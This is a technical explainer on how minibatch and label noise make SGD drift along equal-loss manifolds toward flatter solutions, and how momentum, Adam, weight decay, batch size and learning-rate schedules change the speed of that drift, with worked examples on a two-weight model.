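Minibatch noise persists if some residuals can never reach zero. Suppose the data for the two-weight model contain the same input twice, once with the label 0.5 and once with the label 1.5. The best output is 1, and every point on the usual hyperbola has the same minimal loss of 0.125. At each of these points, a batch of one example has a residual of +0.5 or −0.5. This noise comes entirely from sampling, but it shrinks q exactly as label noise with δ = 0.5 would. Text also has conflicting labels, since the same words can be followed by different ones.

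A large learning rate may be another exception. In a simplified model where the noise variance is proportional to the loss, Wojtowytsch found a threshold learning rate. Below it, the weights should collapse onto the manifold at a point that depends on where they started. Above it, the noise keeps the weights off the manifold, so the loss stays positive and the noise persists. The weights then have a long-run distribution that favors flat regions. However, the model assumes equally strong noise in all directions, unlike real minibatch noise, and Wojtowytsch did not prove that runs from every starting point approach that distribution. The result is a reason to be careful with small-η theory at high learning rates, but it does not give a drift speed.

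### Batch size

Label errors partly cancel within a batch. The regularizer of Damian and colleagues implies that if a batch contains B examples with independent errors of variance σ², the drift per step is proportional to η²σ²/B. In the two-weight model, a batch of 100 copies of the example, each with its own independent label error, would raise seed A's finishing time from about 26,000 steps to 2.6 million.

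Larger batches also mean fewer steps per epoch. A run of E epochs over N examples takes EN/B steps, so its total drift is proportional to

(EN/B) × η²σ²/B = ENσ² × (η/B)²

When the number of epochs and the label noise are fixed, the drift depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table compares four runs of 200 epochs on 50,000 examples, with the first as the reference.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Drift per step | Total drift |
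|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 50,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50,000 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0.02 | 100 | 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

If the batch size and learning rate both double, the run takes half as many steps but drifts twice as far on each, so the total drift is unchanged. Fast time is also unchanged, so the loss converges about as far. Doubling only the batch size reduces the total drift by three quarters.

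This linear scaling rule is accurate only when ηh is small in every steep direction, because it ignores the factor 1/(1 − ηh/2) in each direction's push on the weights. If doubling η raises ηh from 0.5 to 1 in one direction, this factor grows from 1.33 to 2, so the push from that direction is 50% stronger than the rule predicts.

### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes each example by −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which takes the place of the residual. It never reaches zero, because p = 1 would require an infinite output. But the drift speed depends on the square of 1 − p, so minibatch noise becomes about a hundred times less effective as p rises from 90% to 99%. Strictly, there is no equal-loss manifold of finite weights, since larger outputs can always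 reduce the loss further.

We can estimate roughly how quickly the noise fades by supposing that g, the squared length of the gradient of the log-odds, stays constant. Each step raises the log-odds by ηg(1 − p). At high confidence, 1 − p is close to e^(−log-odds), so after k steps it is about 1/(ηgk). Its square falls as 1/k², and the sum of these squares is finite. All the steps after the 10,000th, however many there are, would together add only about as much drift as the 5,000 steps before it.

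Randomly flipping labels prevents this decay. Suppose each label in a two-class problem has a 10% chance of being flipped at every step. The best output is then p = 0.9, where the mean squared residual stays at 0.09. Label smoothing instead gives the network a fixed target of 0.9. The loss averaged over the random flips equals the smoothed loss, so the two methods have the same solutions. With smoothing, however, the network can match every target exactly, and when it does, the minibatch noise vanishes and the drift stops. Li and colleagues note that their label-noise result extends to the logistic loss if the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the Hessian. These flips satisfy that condition, so they also lower the trace of the Hessian.

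### Noise that points along the manifold

A small movement along the manifold leaves the outputs on the training examples unchanged, so the manifold is perpendicular to each output's gradient. Label errors only change how much each of these gradients contributes to the update. At a solution, they therefore push the network perpendicular to the manifold.

Other noise can have a component along the valley. Langevin training, for example, adds independent Gaussian noise of the same variance to every weight's gradient at each step. This noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions. Li and colleagues proved that over about 1/η² steps, isotropic noise produces both a random walk on the manifold and a drift. The drift lowers the product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues rather than their sum, the trace.

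The valley model explains the product. If the kicks have a constant variance c, steeper walls hold the weights closer to the floor, and the variance of the displacement across the valley is about ηc/(2h). The mean movement along the valley becomes

−¼ η² c h′/h per step

which depends on the relative change in steepness, h′/h. This is the slope of ln h, and adding up logarithms over many directions gives the logarithm of the product.

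With label noise, diffusion becomes negligible compared with drift as the learning rate η falls. With isotropic noise, both act over 1/η² steps, so lowering η does not make diffusion small relative to drift. At seed A's end point, with η = 0.01 and isotropic noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each gradient component, drift at its initial speed would cover about 0.08 in 10,000 steps, while the random walk would spread runs over a typical distance of about 0.5. Label noise with δ = 0.5 would instead move seed A from 0.8 to about 0.33 from the flattest solution, with little spread.

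So the direction of the noise affects whether different seeds end up together. Drift brings runs from different starting points closer, while diffusion separates even runs that start at the same point. If the two balance, the starting point may stop affecting where runs end up, though their weights still differ. In the two-weight model with isotropic noise, drift and diffusion do not balance. The long-run density would be proportional to 1/√h, which far out on the curve falls only as one over the distance. The total probability would then be infinite, so the runs keep spreading and never settle into a fixed distribution.

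Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, studied the cases in between, using a valley with noise κ times as strong across the floor as along it. They conclude that the preference for flat solutions is proportional to κ − 1 and so disappears for isotropic noise. This is compatible with the result of Li and colleagues because it concerns a different quantity, the probability density at points on the valley floor. A wide stretch of valley also holds more probability on either side of the floor. When this is included, their formula gives a probability proportional to h^(−κ/2) at each position, where h is the steepness. A place with a quarter of the steepness is then twice as likely at κ = 1 and 16 times as likely at κ = 4. As κ grows, the distribution narrows around the flattest solution.

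In a second model, Yang and colleagues tilted the valley floor slightly, so that the lowest-loss solution was no longer the flattest. The outcome depended on the product of η and a noise strength that decreases as batch size grows. When this product was below a threshold (0.0005 in one simulated valley), runs ended at the lowest-loss solution. Above the threshold, they moved towards flatter solutions, and more noise sped this up until it was strong enough to make training diverge. The search took longest near the threshold, where the effects of the slope and the noise almost cancel. A small difference in loss between solutions can therefore greatly slow the drift or reverse it.

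## How momentum, Adam and weight decay change the speed

The step counts so far assume plain SGD, where each update is the learning rate times the current gradient. Most training runs add momentum, use Adam or apply weight decay, all of which change how far the weights move in response to a gradient of a given size. The drift per step is proportional to the square of that distance, so an ordinary setting can change the number of steps needed a hundredfold.

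### Momentum

An optimizer with momentum updates the weights with a running sum of past gradients:

new sum = β × old sum + gradient
new weights = old weights − η × new sum

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, the update grows to 1/(1 − β) times its size without momentum. At the common setting β = 0.9, the weights then move ten times as far per step, so η/(1 − β) is a sensible measure of the effective learning rate.

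Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, worked out how momentum affects the drift under label noise. Their argument follows the valley picture. Momentum raises the variance of the displacement across the valley by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which makes the mean slope along the valley steeper by the same factor. The running sum then amplifies that slope by another 1/(1 − β). With label errors of ±δ, the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance along the manifold is therefore about

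(1 − β)² / (δ²η²)

This is the plain SGD law with the effective learning rate in place of η.

Momentum also slows the weights' settling into their usual fluctuations across the valley. The running sum retains old gradients for about 1/(1 − β) steps, and when β is close to 1, settling takes about that long. The drift depends on those fluctuations, so the longer of the settling time and the drift time determines how long the run needs to be. The table shows both times for the two-weight model with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, where q = uv measures the remaining distance.

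| β | Memory of the running sum, in steps | Steps for q to shrink by a factor of e, by the drift formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |

At β = 0.9, seed A would finish in about 260 steps instead of 26,000. The last row is no longer believable, because the weights can't drift far in one step when their fluctuations take 100 steps to develop.

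The best β is near the point where the two times are equal. Ignoring constants, this happens when (1 − β)³ = δ²η², so 1 − β should be proportional to η^(2/3). Both times are then proportional to η^(−2/3), while the number of steps plain SGD takes is proportional to η^(−2). If η falls by a factor of 1,000, the drift takes 100 times as long with this tuning and a million times as long without momentum.

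Cowsik and colleagues also proved that the drift under label noise still lowers the trace of the Hessian. However, their theorem applies in the limit where the noise goes to zero before η does. In that limit the drift is always much slower than the settling, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where the two times are equal. The exponent 2/3 comes from setting the two times equal, and the support for it is mostly experimental.

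### Testing the two-thirds rule

The cleanest test used a small network whose output is the product of two layers of weights. Cowsik and colleagues could solve this model, including the constant C in 1 − β = Cη^(2/3). They trained it on five data points at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and tried several exponents. The time was shortest with an exponent of 2/3, and the fitted C was about 0.2, against a predicted 0.17. The same exponent was best when they added tanh or ReLU activations. In the solved model, C is proportional to the cube root of 1/(examples × width), so bigger models and data sets need a β closer to 1.

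They also tested momentum on a matrix sensing problem the same size as Blanc and colleagues'. With η = 0.1 and label noise of variance 0.1, momentum made both the Hessian trace and the test error fall faster. The same intermediate β, about 0.996 from their fit, was best for both, which confirms that there can be too much momentum. The experiment doesn't test the exponent, because they used a single learning rate and assumed the 2/3 rule when calculating C. Their value of C was also about twice the upper bound they had estimated from theory.

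The most realistic test used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. It had three stages:

1. Full-batch gradient descent without random label noise ran until the network classified every training image correctly, which took 1,119 epochs.
2. From that one starting point, SGD with batches of 512 ran for 200 epochs at many combinations of η and β, with 20% of labels randomly wrong at each step.
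3. Full-batch training brought the weights back to the manifold before the test. Without this stage, runs with high β would have looked worse than they were, because momentum spreads the weights further from the valley floor.

For each η, Cowsik and colleagues found the β with the highest test accuracy. The best 1 − β was about 0.11η^0.660, an exponent close to 2/3. At η = 0.001, the fit gives a β of about 0.9989, well above the usual 0.9. A similar test on a six-layer network trained on pictures of clothing gave an exponent that was consistent with 2/3 but poorly determined.

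The ResNet result is indirect evidence about speed. Cowsik and colleagues selected β by test accuracy after a fixed number of epochs, so they had to assume that the run that drifted furthest would also generalize best. They did not measure how long the drift took to finish, so the η^(−2/3) law remains an inference for large networks.

### Does momentum do anything that a larger learning rate would not?

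*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares SGD with and without momentum at the same effective learning rate, for example η = 0.01 with β = 0.9 against plain SGD at η = 0.1. It proves that, as the effective learning rate goes to zero, both methods follow the same equation along the manifold over any fixed multiple of 1/(effective learning rate)² steps.

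Averaging gradients reduces the noise in each step but barely reduces the total over a long run. At β = 0.9, if the gradient noise is independent from step to step, the variance of each update is 19 times smaller than in matched plain SGD. But successive updates share most of their noise, so their errors add up instead of partly canceling. After any number of steps, the total variance is lower than plain SGD's by less than the variance of ten plain SGD steps, which is negligible over a drift lasting thousands of steps.

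The two papers give the same drift law but hold different quantities fixed. Cowsik and colleagues hold η fixed and raise β, which raises the effective learning rate. When 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3), the effective learning rate is proportional to η^(1/3). Their accelerated drift therefore still takes about 1/(effective learning rate)² steps, which is proportional to η^(−2/3).

The optimum of Cowsik and colleagues lies outside the range covered by the theorem of Wang and colleagues. The theorem allows 1 − β to shrink along with the effective learning rate, but only more slowly. At the optimum, 1 − β shrinks as the square of the effective learning rate. Wang and colleagues warn that momentum this heavy usually slows or disrupts optimization, whereas Cowsik and colleagues find the fastest drift there. They may disagree less than it seems, since the warning concerns fitting the data and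 the drift result concerns runs that start on the manifold.

Momentum does allow stable training at effective learning rates that plain SGD cannot use. In a direction of steepness h, plain SGD settles only if ηh is below 2. Cowsik and colleagues' formula for how a displacement decays implies that momentum raises this limit to 2(1 + β). At β = 0.9, the effective learning rate times h can therefore reach 38. Seed B ends its fit at h ≈ 50. Plain SGD at η = 0.1 would leave the valley there, but momentum with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, which has the same effective learning rate, is stable and should finish the drift in about 450 steps.

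Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and found that momentum made little difference at a batch size of 1,024 but helped considerably at larger batch sizes, where the best learning rate is higher. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on five tasks, accuracy with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, momentum gave higher accuracy at an effective learning rate of 0.2. Its advantage shrank when they divided the learning rate, took correspondingly more steps and increased the noise to keep its total effect the same. These tests measure accuracy, not position on the manifold, but they suggest that momentum helps by handling large steps rather than by reducing noise.

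The first step in estimating drift is to check whether a paper reports η or η/(1 − β) as the learning rate. With β = 0.9, using η in place of η/(1 − β) underestimates the speed of drift by a factor of 100.

### Adam heads for a different solution

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running mean of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

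η × mean gradient / (√(mean squared gradient) + a small constant)

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly past values decay in Adam's two running means. Because the first is a mean rather than a sum, raising β₁ does not raise the effective learning rate. Li, Wen and Lyu also found that β₁ does not affect which solutions the drift favors.

Adam has been proved to drift along the manifold over about 1/η² steps, as SGD does, if it starts close enough to it. The error of the limiting equation for this drift is at most of order η^0.25, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a learning rate η ten times lower reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.8.

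Under label noise, Adam does not lower the trace of the Hessian H. It lowers

tr(Diag(H)^½)

which is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The square root comes from Adam's division. At a solution, the gradient is pure noise, and the mean squared gradient for weight i is δ²Hᵢᵢ. Adam therefore divides by δ√Hᵢᵢ. The push that would have followed the slope of Hᵢᵢ now follows that slope divided by √Hᵢᵢ, and this is twice the slope of √Hᵢᵢ.

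The change of target can help or hurt. Li, Wen and Lyu trained the model with one pair of weights per feature on 10,000 features, of which 50 mattered. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as they added data. In matrix factorization, where the true matrix has low rank, Adam reduced its own sharpness measure but left the trace high, and its test error was higher than SGD's. These experiments don't measure how the time Adam takes to reach its solution depends on η.

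### The theorem needs an unusually slow β₂

The proof assumes that 1 − β₂ is of order η². The running mean of squared gradients then changes about as slowly as the weights drift, so the limiting equation can describe both. But people normally keep β₂ fixed when they change η. For the theorem to apply, the last column of the table should stay roughly constant.

| η | β₂ | Memory, 1/(1 − β₂) steps | Drift scale, 1/η² steps | (1 − β₂)/η² |
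|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 0.0003 | 0.95 | 20 | 11 million | 560,000 |

A ratio of 1 at η = 0.001 would require β₂ = 0.999999. Li, Wen and Lyu explain that when β₂ is far from 1, the mean changes too quickly for their method to track its effect. They leave even intermediate cases to future work.

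The same drift seems likely to occur at ordinary settings, though nobody has proved it. The paper's matrix-factorization runs used β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, and the sharpness measure fell as predicted. This β₂ gives a memory of 1,000 steps, which is long enough to average out most of the noise and short enough to keep up with a drift that takes a million steps.

### Weaker noise does not slow Adam

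SGD's drift per step is proportional to η²δ², so weaker label noise slows it. Adam compensates for the change. Near a solution, it divides each gradient by a typical size proportional to δ, so its effective learning rate is proportional to η/δ. Putting this into the SGD law gives

(η/δ)² × δ² = η²

and δ disappears.

The limiting equation leads to the same result. Let S be the matrix of Adam's per-weight scaling factors. Measuring every weight in units of the square root of its factor turns Adam into SGD for as long as S stays fixed. Converting the SGD drift back to the original units gives two factors of S, each proportional to 1/δ, and a noise variance of δ². (Li, Wen and Lyu print the equation with a third factor of S, but this change of units produces only two.)

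In the two-weight model, a direct calculation shows that Adam lowers v² by about η² per step, whatever the value of δ. The table uses η = 0.001, with β₂ = 0.999 for Adam, and gives the number of steps needed to bring the sharpness within 1% of its minimum.

| | SGD, δ = 0.5 | SGD, δ = 0.05 | Adam, either δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 2.6 million | 260 million | about 0.6 million |
| Seed B | 4.5 million | 450 million | about 5.8 million |

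Adam is not always faster. At the higher noise level, seed B takes longer with Adam than with SGD, because Adam's steps don't grow where the loss is steep.

The small constant in Adam's denominator limits this compensation. Once δ√Hᵢᵢ falls well below the constant, the denominator stops shrinking, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum and a fixed learning rate. Li, Wen and Lyu derive a formula for the sharpness that Adam lowers when the constant is not negligible. In the limit of weak noise, this sharpness becomes proportional to the ordinary trace. The argument can also fail because very weak noise can raise the effective learning rate so far that steps overshoot the valley floor. It can fail, too, if the noise vanishes within the averaging time of the squared-gradient mean, as can happen during a fast exact fit. The denominator then stays large while the gradients disappear, so Adam's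 steps vanish too.

Batch size also matters less for Adam. A larger batch only weakens the noise, which doesn't change Adam's drift per step. Over a fixed number of epochs at batch size B and learning rate η, Adam's total drift is therefore proportional to η²/B, while SGD's is proportional to (η/B)². To keep the drift the same when the batch size doubles, Adam needs a learning rate √2 times higher, rather than the doubling SGD needs.

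### Weight decay in networks with normalization layers

Weight decay multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. It works differently in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. If normalization follows every trained layer, doubling all the weights doesn't change the output, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

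The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, because moving along that vector doesn't change the loss, and the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the vector's length. A step of a given size also turns a long vector less than a short one. Together, these effects make the effective learning rate for the vector's direction η/length².

Noise and weight decay pull the length in opposite directions. Each perpendicular kick makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. If σ² is the total variance of the gradient noise at length 1, a step adds η²σ²/length² to the squared length, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ × length². The two balance when

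length⁴ = ησ² / (2λ)

At that length, the square of the effective learning rate is 2ηλ/σ². The drift speed is proportional to this square, so the drift takes about 1/(ηλ) steps. The 1/η² law still holds, but the η in it is now the effective learning rate, which depends on weight decay.

Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, turned this into a theorem. The earlier result by Li, Wang and Arora doesn't apply directly, because the loss with weight decay has no minimum here: shrinking the weights always lowers the penalty and never affects the fit. Li, Wang and Yu therefore divide the weights by their predicted length and measure progress by T, the sum of the squared effective learning rates. In these terms the process again has a strong force towards a manifold and slow movement along it. With σ = 1 and a starting length of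 1, reaching progress T takes

ln(1 + (2λ/η)(e^(2T) − 1)) / (4ηλ)

steps. Without weight decay, the length keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling, so each further unit of progress multiplies the length of the run by about seven. The table applies the formula to two pairs of settings.

| Progress T | η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 | η = 0.001, no decay | η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 | η = 0.1, no decay |
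|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 3.2 million | 310 | 320 |
| 3 | 28,000 | 200 million | 8,100 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 38,000 | 11 billion | 27,000 | 1.1 million |

When λ is much larger than η, 1/(ηλ) is far below 1/η², and weight decay quickly shortens the vector and speeds up the drift from the start. When λ is much smaller than η, as in many image-classifier recipes, weight decay has little effect at first but later prevents the slowdown.

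### What the equilibrium proof assumes

Li, Wang and Yu also proved that the weights' direction eventually follows the same probability distribution from every starting point near the manifold. Because this equilibrium is a distribution over solutions, two runs can both reach it and still have different weights.

The proof assumes that the learning rate η stays below some fixed multiple of the weight decay λ. It also assumes that the manifold is connected, since runs on separate pieces could never share a distribution, and that it has finite extent once the length of the weight vector is fixed, since otherwise the weights could keep spreading. The manifold must also be analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Finally, the noise must be non-degenerate, meaning that it pushes the weights along the manifold in every direction that changes more than the vector's length.

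Non-degeneracy is hard to satisfy in a large network. Label noise at an exact fit has no component along the manifold. Minibatch noise is made up of one gradient error per training example, so with 50,000 images it covers fewer than 50,000 directions, while the manifold for the image classifier with 11 million weights had about 10.5 million dimensions. Data augmentation would add directions, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes SGD noise as extremely uneven across directions, so many of them could still receive almost no noise.

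Li, Wang and Yu tested the time formula on a normalized linear model with ten weights, whose solutions form a circle. They added noise in every direction and made 60 runs at each of three learning rates, all from the same starting point. Their formula, which includes a logarithm, fit the spread of the runs around the circle better than a plain 1/(ηλ) law did.

They also trained a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005. At that learning rate, the length of the weight vector, the training accuracy and the test accuracy all leveled off within 100 epochs. But when they lowered the learning rate at different times and then finished training, lowering it later gave better test accuracy, even well after epoch 100. Here 1/(ηλ) is 2,500 steps, or about six epochs at a batch size of 128, so reaching equilibrium evidently took many times longer than that. Li, Wang and Yu note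 that the T needed to reach equilibrium is unknown, so 1/(ηλ) is only a unit for measuring that time.

Neither theorem covers AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that language-model developers commonly use, so estimates of its weight-decay time are based on analogy and measurement. The table lists the laws for persistent noise, without the constants that depend on the network.

| Optimizer | Steps needed | Main conditions |
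|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1/(δ²η²) | Label noise of constant strength, small η |
| SGD with momentum | (1 − β)²/(δ²η²) | Drift slower than the 1/(1 − β) steps of memory |
| SGD with 1 − β proportional to η^(2/3) | η^(−2/3) | Label noise; exponent from a matching argument and experiments |
| Adam | 1/η², for any δ | Proof needs 1 − β₂ of order η² and no weight decay; small constant negligible |
| SGD with normalization and weight decay | 1/(ηλ), with a logarithmic factor | η at most a fixed multiple of λ; connected manifold of finite extent; non-degenerate noise |

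## How much drift a schedule leaves room for

The step counts for SGD, momentum and Adam assume a constant learning rate, but most runs lower the rate during training. Halving the rate halves the progress on the loss per step but quarters the drift along the manifold. A schedule can therefore leave enough training for the loss to converge and still remove most of the drift. We can estimate both effects before training starts from fast time, the sum of the learning rates, and slow time, the sum of their squares.

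### The loss follows fast time

Recent work on predicting loss curves relies heavily on fast time, usually under the name intrinsic time. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that, when the learning rate varies, its accumulated value reflects the amount of optimization better than the number of updates does. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to Transformers trained on the CIFAR-5M image dataset. Its formula has one term that depends only on fast time and another for the extra loss due to gradient noise. Its predictions closely matched the measured curves across schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

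*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) covers an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component. The learning part of the paper's fitted loss curves is the same for cosine, late-decay and cyclic schedules when plotted against intrinsic time. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted formula already makes that part a function of intrinsic time.

Fast time alone predicts the loss well only until weight decay has had time to act. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Early in training, runs with the same learning rate had nearly the same loss curve. Later, the curves matched when the product of learning rate and weight decay was the same.

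Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, use a formula that makes the contrast with slow time clear. Up to constant factors, the expected error is

S(fast time) + sum over past steps of K(fast time since that step) × (rate at that step)²

The function S describes how the error would fall without noise. Each step also adds noise in proportion to its squared learning rate, and K describes how the effect of that noise fades as training continues. If K were always 1, the second term would be slow time.

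In the valley picture, the effect of a kick across the valley fades in this way, while movement along the floor accumulates. The formula describes a linear model whose loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it does not include any drift towards flatter solutions.

### Slow time for common schedules

The limiting equation for drift extends to varying learning rates. Wang and colleagues proved that when the rate is a fraction g of a reference rate, the drift is g² times as fast and the random part of the motion is multiplied by g. The variance of the random part is therefore multiplied by g², so the schedule affects both drift and diffusion only through slow time. The theorem holds in the limit of small learning rates and requires that the rate not jump up and down without limit during the run.

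Now take a run of N steps with peak rate η, and let x be the fraction of the run completed. Slow time is Nη² times the average of g² over the run:

- A constant rate has g = 1 throughout, so the average is 1.
- Linear decay to zero has g = 1 − x. The average of (1 − x)² is 1/3.
- Cosine decay to zero has g = ½(1 + cos πx), so g² = ¼(1 + 2 cos πx + cos² πx). The cosine averages to 0 and its square to ½, which gives ¼ × 1.5 = 3/8.
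- Dividing the rate by ten at 50% of the run and again at 75% gives ½ + ¼ × 0.01 + ¼ × 0.0001, or about 0.503.
- Holding the rate constant for 80% of the run and then lowering it linearly to zero gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.867.

In the two-weight model with label noise of δ = 0.5, the product q = uv, which records where the run started, decays as exp(−slow time). The table applies this to 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.01, so Nη² = 1. The last row uses a lower constant rate.

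| Schedule | Fast time | Slow time | Share of q removed | Steps for seed A to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 63% | 26,000 |
| Cosine to zero | 50 | 0.375 | 31% | 69,000 |
| Linear to zero | 50 | 0.333 | 28% | 77,000 |
| Divided by ten at 50% and 75% | 53 | 0.503 | 40% | 51,000 |
| Constant, linear decay over last 20% | 90 | 0.867 | 58% | 30,000 |
| Constant, 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 2.6 million |

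These figures are for a model that has already fitted its target, and they leave out the corrections for finite step size. For seed A at η = 0.01, including them makes the drift about 4% faster at first.

The loss has plenty of time to converge in every row. Even at η = 0.001, it settles within hundreds of steps, and q falls by only 1% over the thousands of steps that follow.

Among schedules with the same peak rate, those that keep the rate high for longest give the most drift. If we hold fast time fixed instead, a constant rate gives the least drift, because the average of the squared rates is never smaller than the square of the average rate. A cosine schedule with a peak of 0.01 has the same fast time as a constant rate of 0.005, but its slow time is 0.375 instead of 0.25. For a given total learning rate, then, the peak matters most.

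### Schedules tuned for the loss

People choose schedules to get a low final error, and this choice can increase or decrease slow time. Li, Wang and colleagues worked out which schedule minimizes the final error in their linear model, given the length of the run and a stability limit on the learning rate. The best schedule depends on how hard the task is, meaning how much of the target lies in directions that the model learns slowly.

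For easy tasks, the learning rate should decay from the start, roughly as (1 − x)^m with m greater than 1. The average of g² is then 1/(2m + 1), which is less than a third. The best peak rate also falls as the run gets longer. In one case covered by their formula, making the run eight times as long halves the best peak rate. Each step then contributes a quarter as much slow time, so the total only doubles.

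For hard tasks, the learning rate should stay at the stability limit for most of the run and decay only near the end. Slow time then grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Many large training runs now use such a schedule, called warmup–stable–decay, in which the constant stage can take up 80% of the run. At the same peak rate, the late-decay schedule in the table has 2.3 times the slow time of a cosine schedule.

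A small experiment supports the distinction. An 18-layer image classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, either to recognize all 100 classes or only to separate animals from everything else. Each run warmed up the learning rate for the first 10% of training, held it constant and then lowered it linearly. The best schedule for 100 classes spent 40% of the time after warmup on decay, while the best for two classes started to decay right after warmup. By the calculation above, the slow times are about 0.69 and 0.33 of Nη². The runs lasted only five epochs and the results average three runs per setting, so the exact optimum is uncertain. But the results suggest that the most accurate schedule can allow about twice as much drift on one task as on another, even with the same images and network.

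### Late decay settles the weights

When the learning rate drops near the end of a run, the loss often drops with it. Most of this fall can come from the weights settling towards the valley floor at the place they had already reached, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that training has found a better solution.

With label noise, the variance of the displacement across the valley is about ½ηδ², which raises the loss against the clean labels by about ¼ηhδ², where h is the steepness of the walls. At seed A's end point with δ = 0.5, the extra loss is 0.0053 at η = 0.01 and 0.00053 at η = 0.001. After a tenfold cut in η, almost all of this improvement happens within 300 steps, during which q falls by 0.03%.

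Gradual decay works in a similar way. In the late-decay schedule from the table, the last 2,000 steps reduce the variance across the valley by a factor of about eleven but reduce q by only 6%, whereas the 8,000 steps before them reduce q by 55%. The drift is even more concentrated under a cosine schedule, where the first fifth of the run accounts for half the slow time and the last quarter for 0.3%.

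*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) compares two ways to remove fluctuations, decaying the learning rate η and taking an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights over recent steps. In its one-weight quadratic model, each step adds fresh noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Lowering η makes the fluctuations smaller, whereas averaging smooths the recorded weights while the run keeps fluctuating. Decay therefore reduces slow time, but averaging leaves it unchanged.

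An extreme case appears in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging* (2021). One of its training methods ends with ten epochs at a constant rate of 0.0001, after a stage that starts at 0.1. The 12,500 steps in those ten epochs have a combined slow time of 0.000125. A single step at the initial rate of 0.1 has a slow time of 0.01, eighty times as much.

Some runs raise the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate. Under SGD with persistent noise, the drift per epoch depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so a tenfold larger batch reduces drift as much as a tenfold lower learning rate does.

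Harada and Iiduka (2024), in *Convergence of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, found that image classifiers trained with repeatedly doubled batch sizes had lower test error and lower measured sharpness than those trained with a constant batch size and learning rate. Their optimizer directly reduces the highest loss in a small neighborhood of the weights, which can lead it to flat solutions even when there is little gradient noise. The experiment therefore does not measure the drift caused by noise, and its result does not contradict the idea that noise drives the network towards flat solutions.

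### Schedules that put a limit on the drift

The classical theory of noisy optimization recommends schedules under which the total drift is finite, however long training lasts. It goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They wanted to find the level of an input, such as a dose, at which the average response to an experiment equals a chosen target, using only noisy measurements. Their method changes the input after each measurement:

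new input = old input + aₙ × (target − measured response)

SGD has the same form, with the gradient as the response and zero as the target. Robbins and Monro proved that the input converges to the right level if the step sizes aₙ have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, though their proof uses a slightly stronger version of the first condition. A schedule proportional to 1/n satisfies both, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit while the squares of its terms sum to π²/6, about 1.64.

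The proof tracks the average squared distance from the solution. At each step, noise increases it by at most a constant times aₙ², where aₙ is the step size, and the pull towards the solution reduces it by an amount proportional to aₙ. The total disturbance from noise is limited because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, while the infinite sum of the step sizes lets the pull overcome any starting distance.

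In the terms used here, these conditions require infinite fast time and finite slow time. If the noise has constant strength, finite slow time also limits the total drift. For small α, the schedule η₀/(1 + αk), where k is the step number, has a slow time of about η₀²/α over an endless run, the same as 1/α steps at the initial rate. With η₀ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this is 0.1. In the two-weight model with δ = 0.5, label noise can then remove at most about 10% of q, even after a billion steps. For seed A to finish, 1/α would have to be more than 26,000.

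Robbins and Monro assumed that there is only one solution, so even with the limit, their method ended in the same place from every starting point. On an equal-loss manifold, the same schedule still brings the weights to a solution, but which one they reach can depend on the seed, however long training runs.

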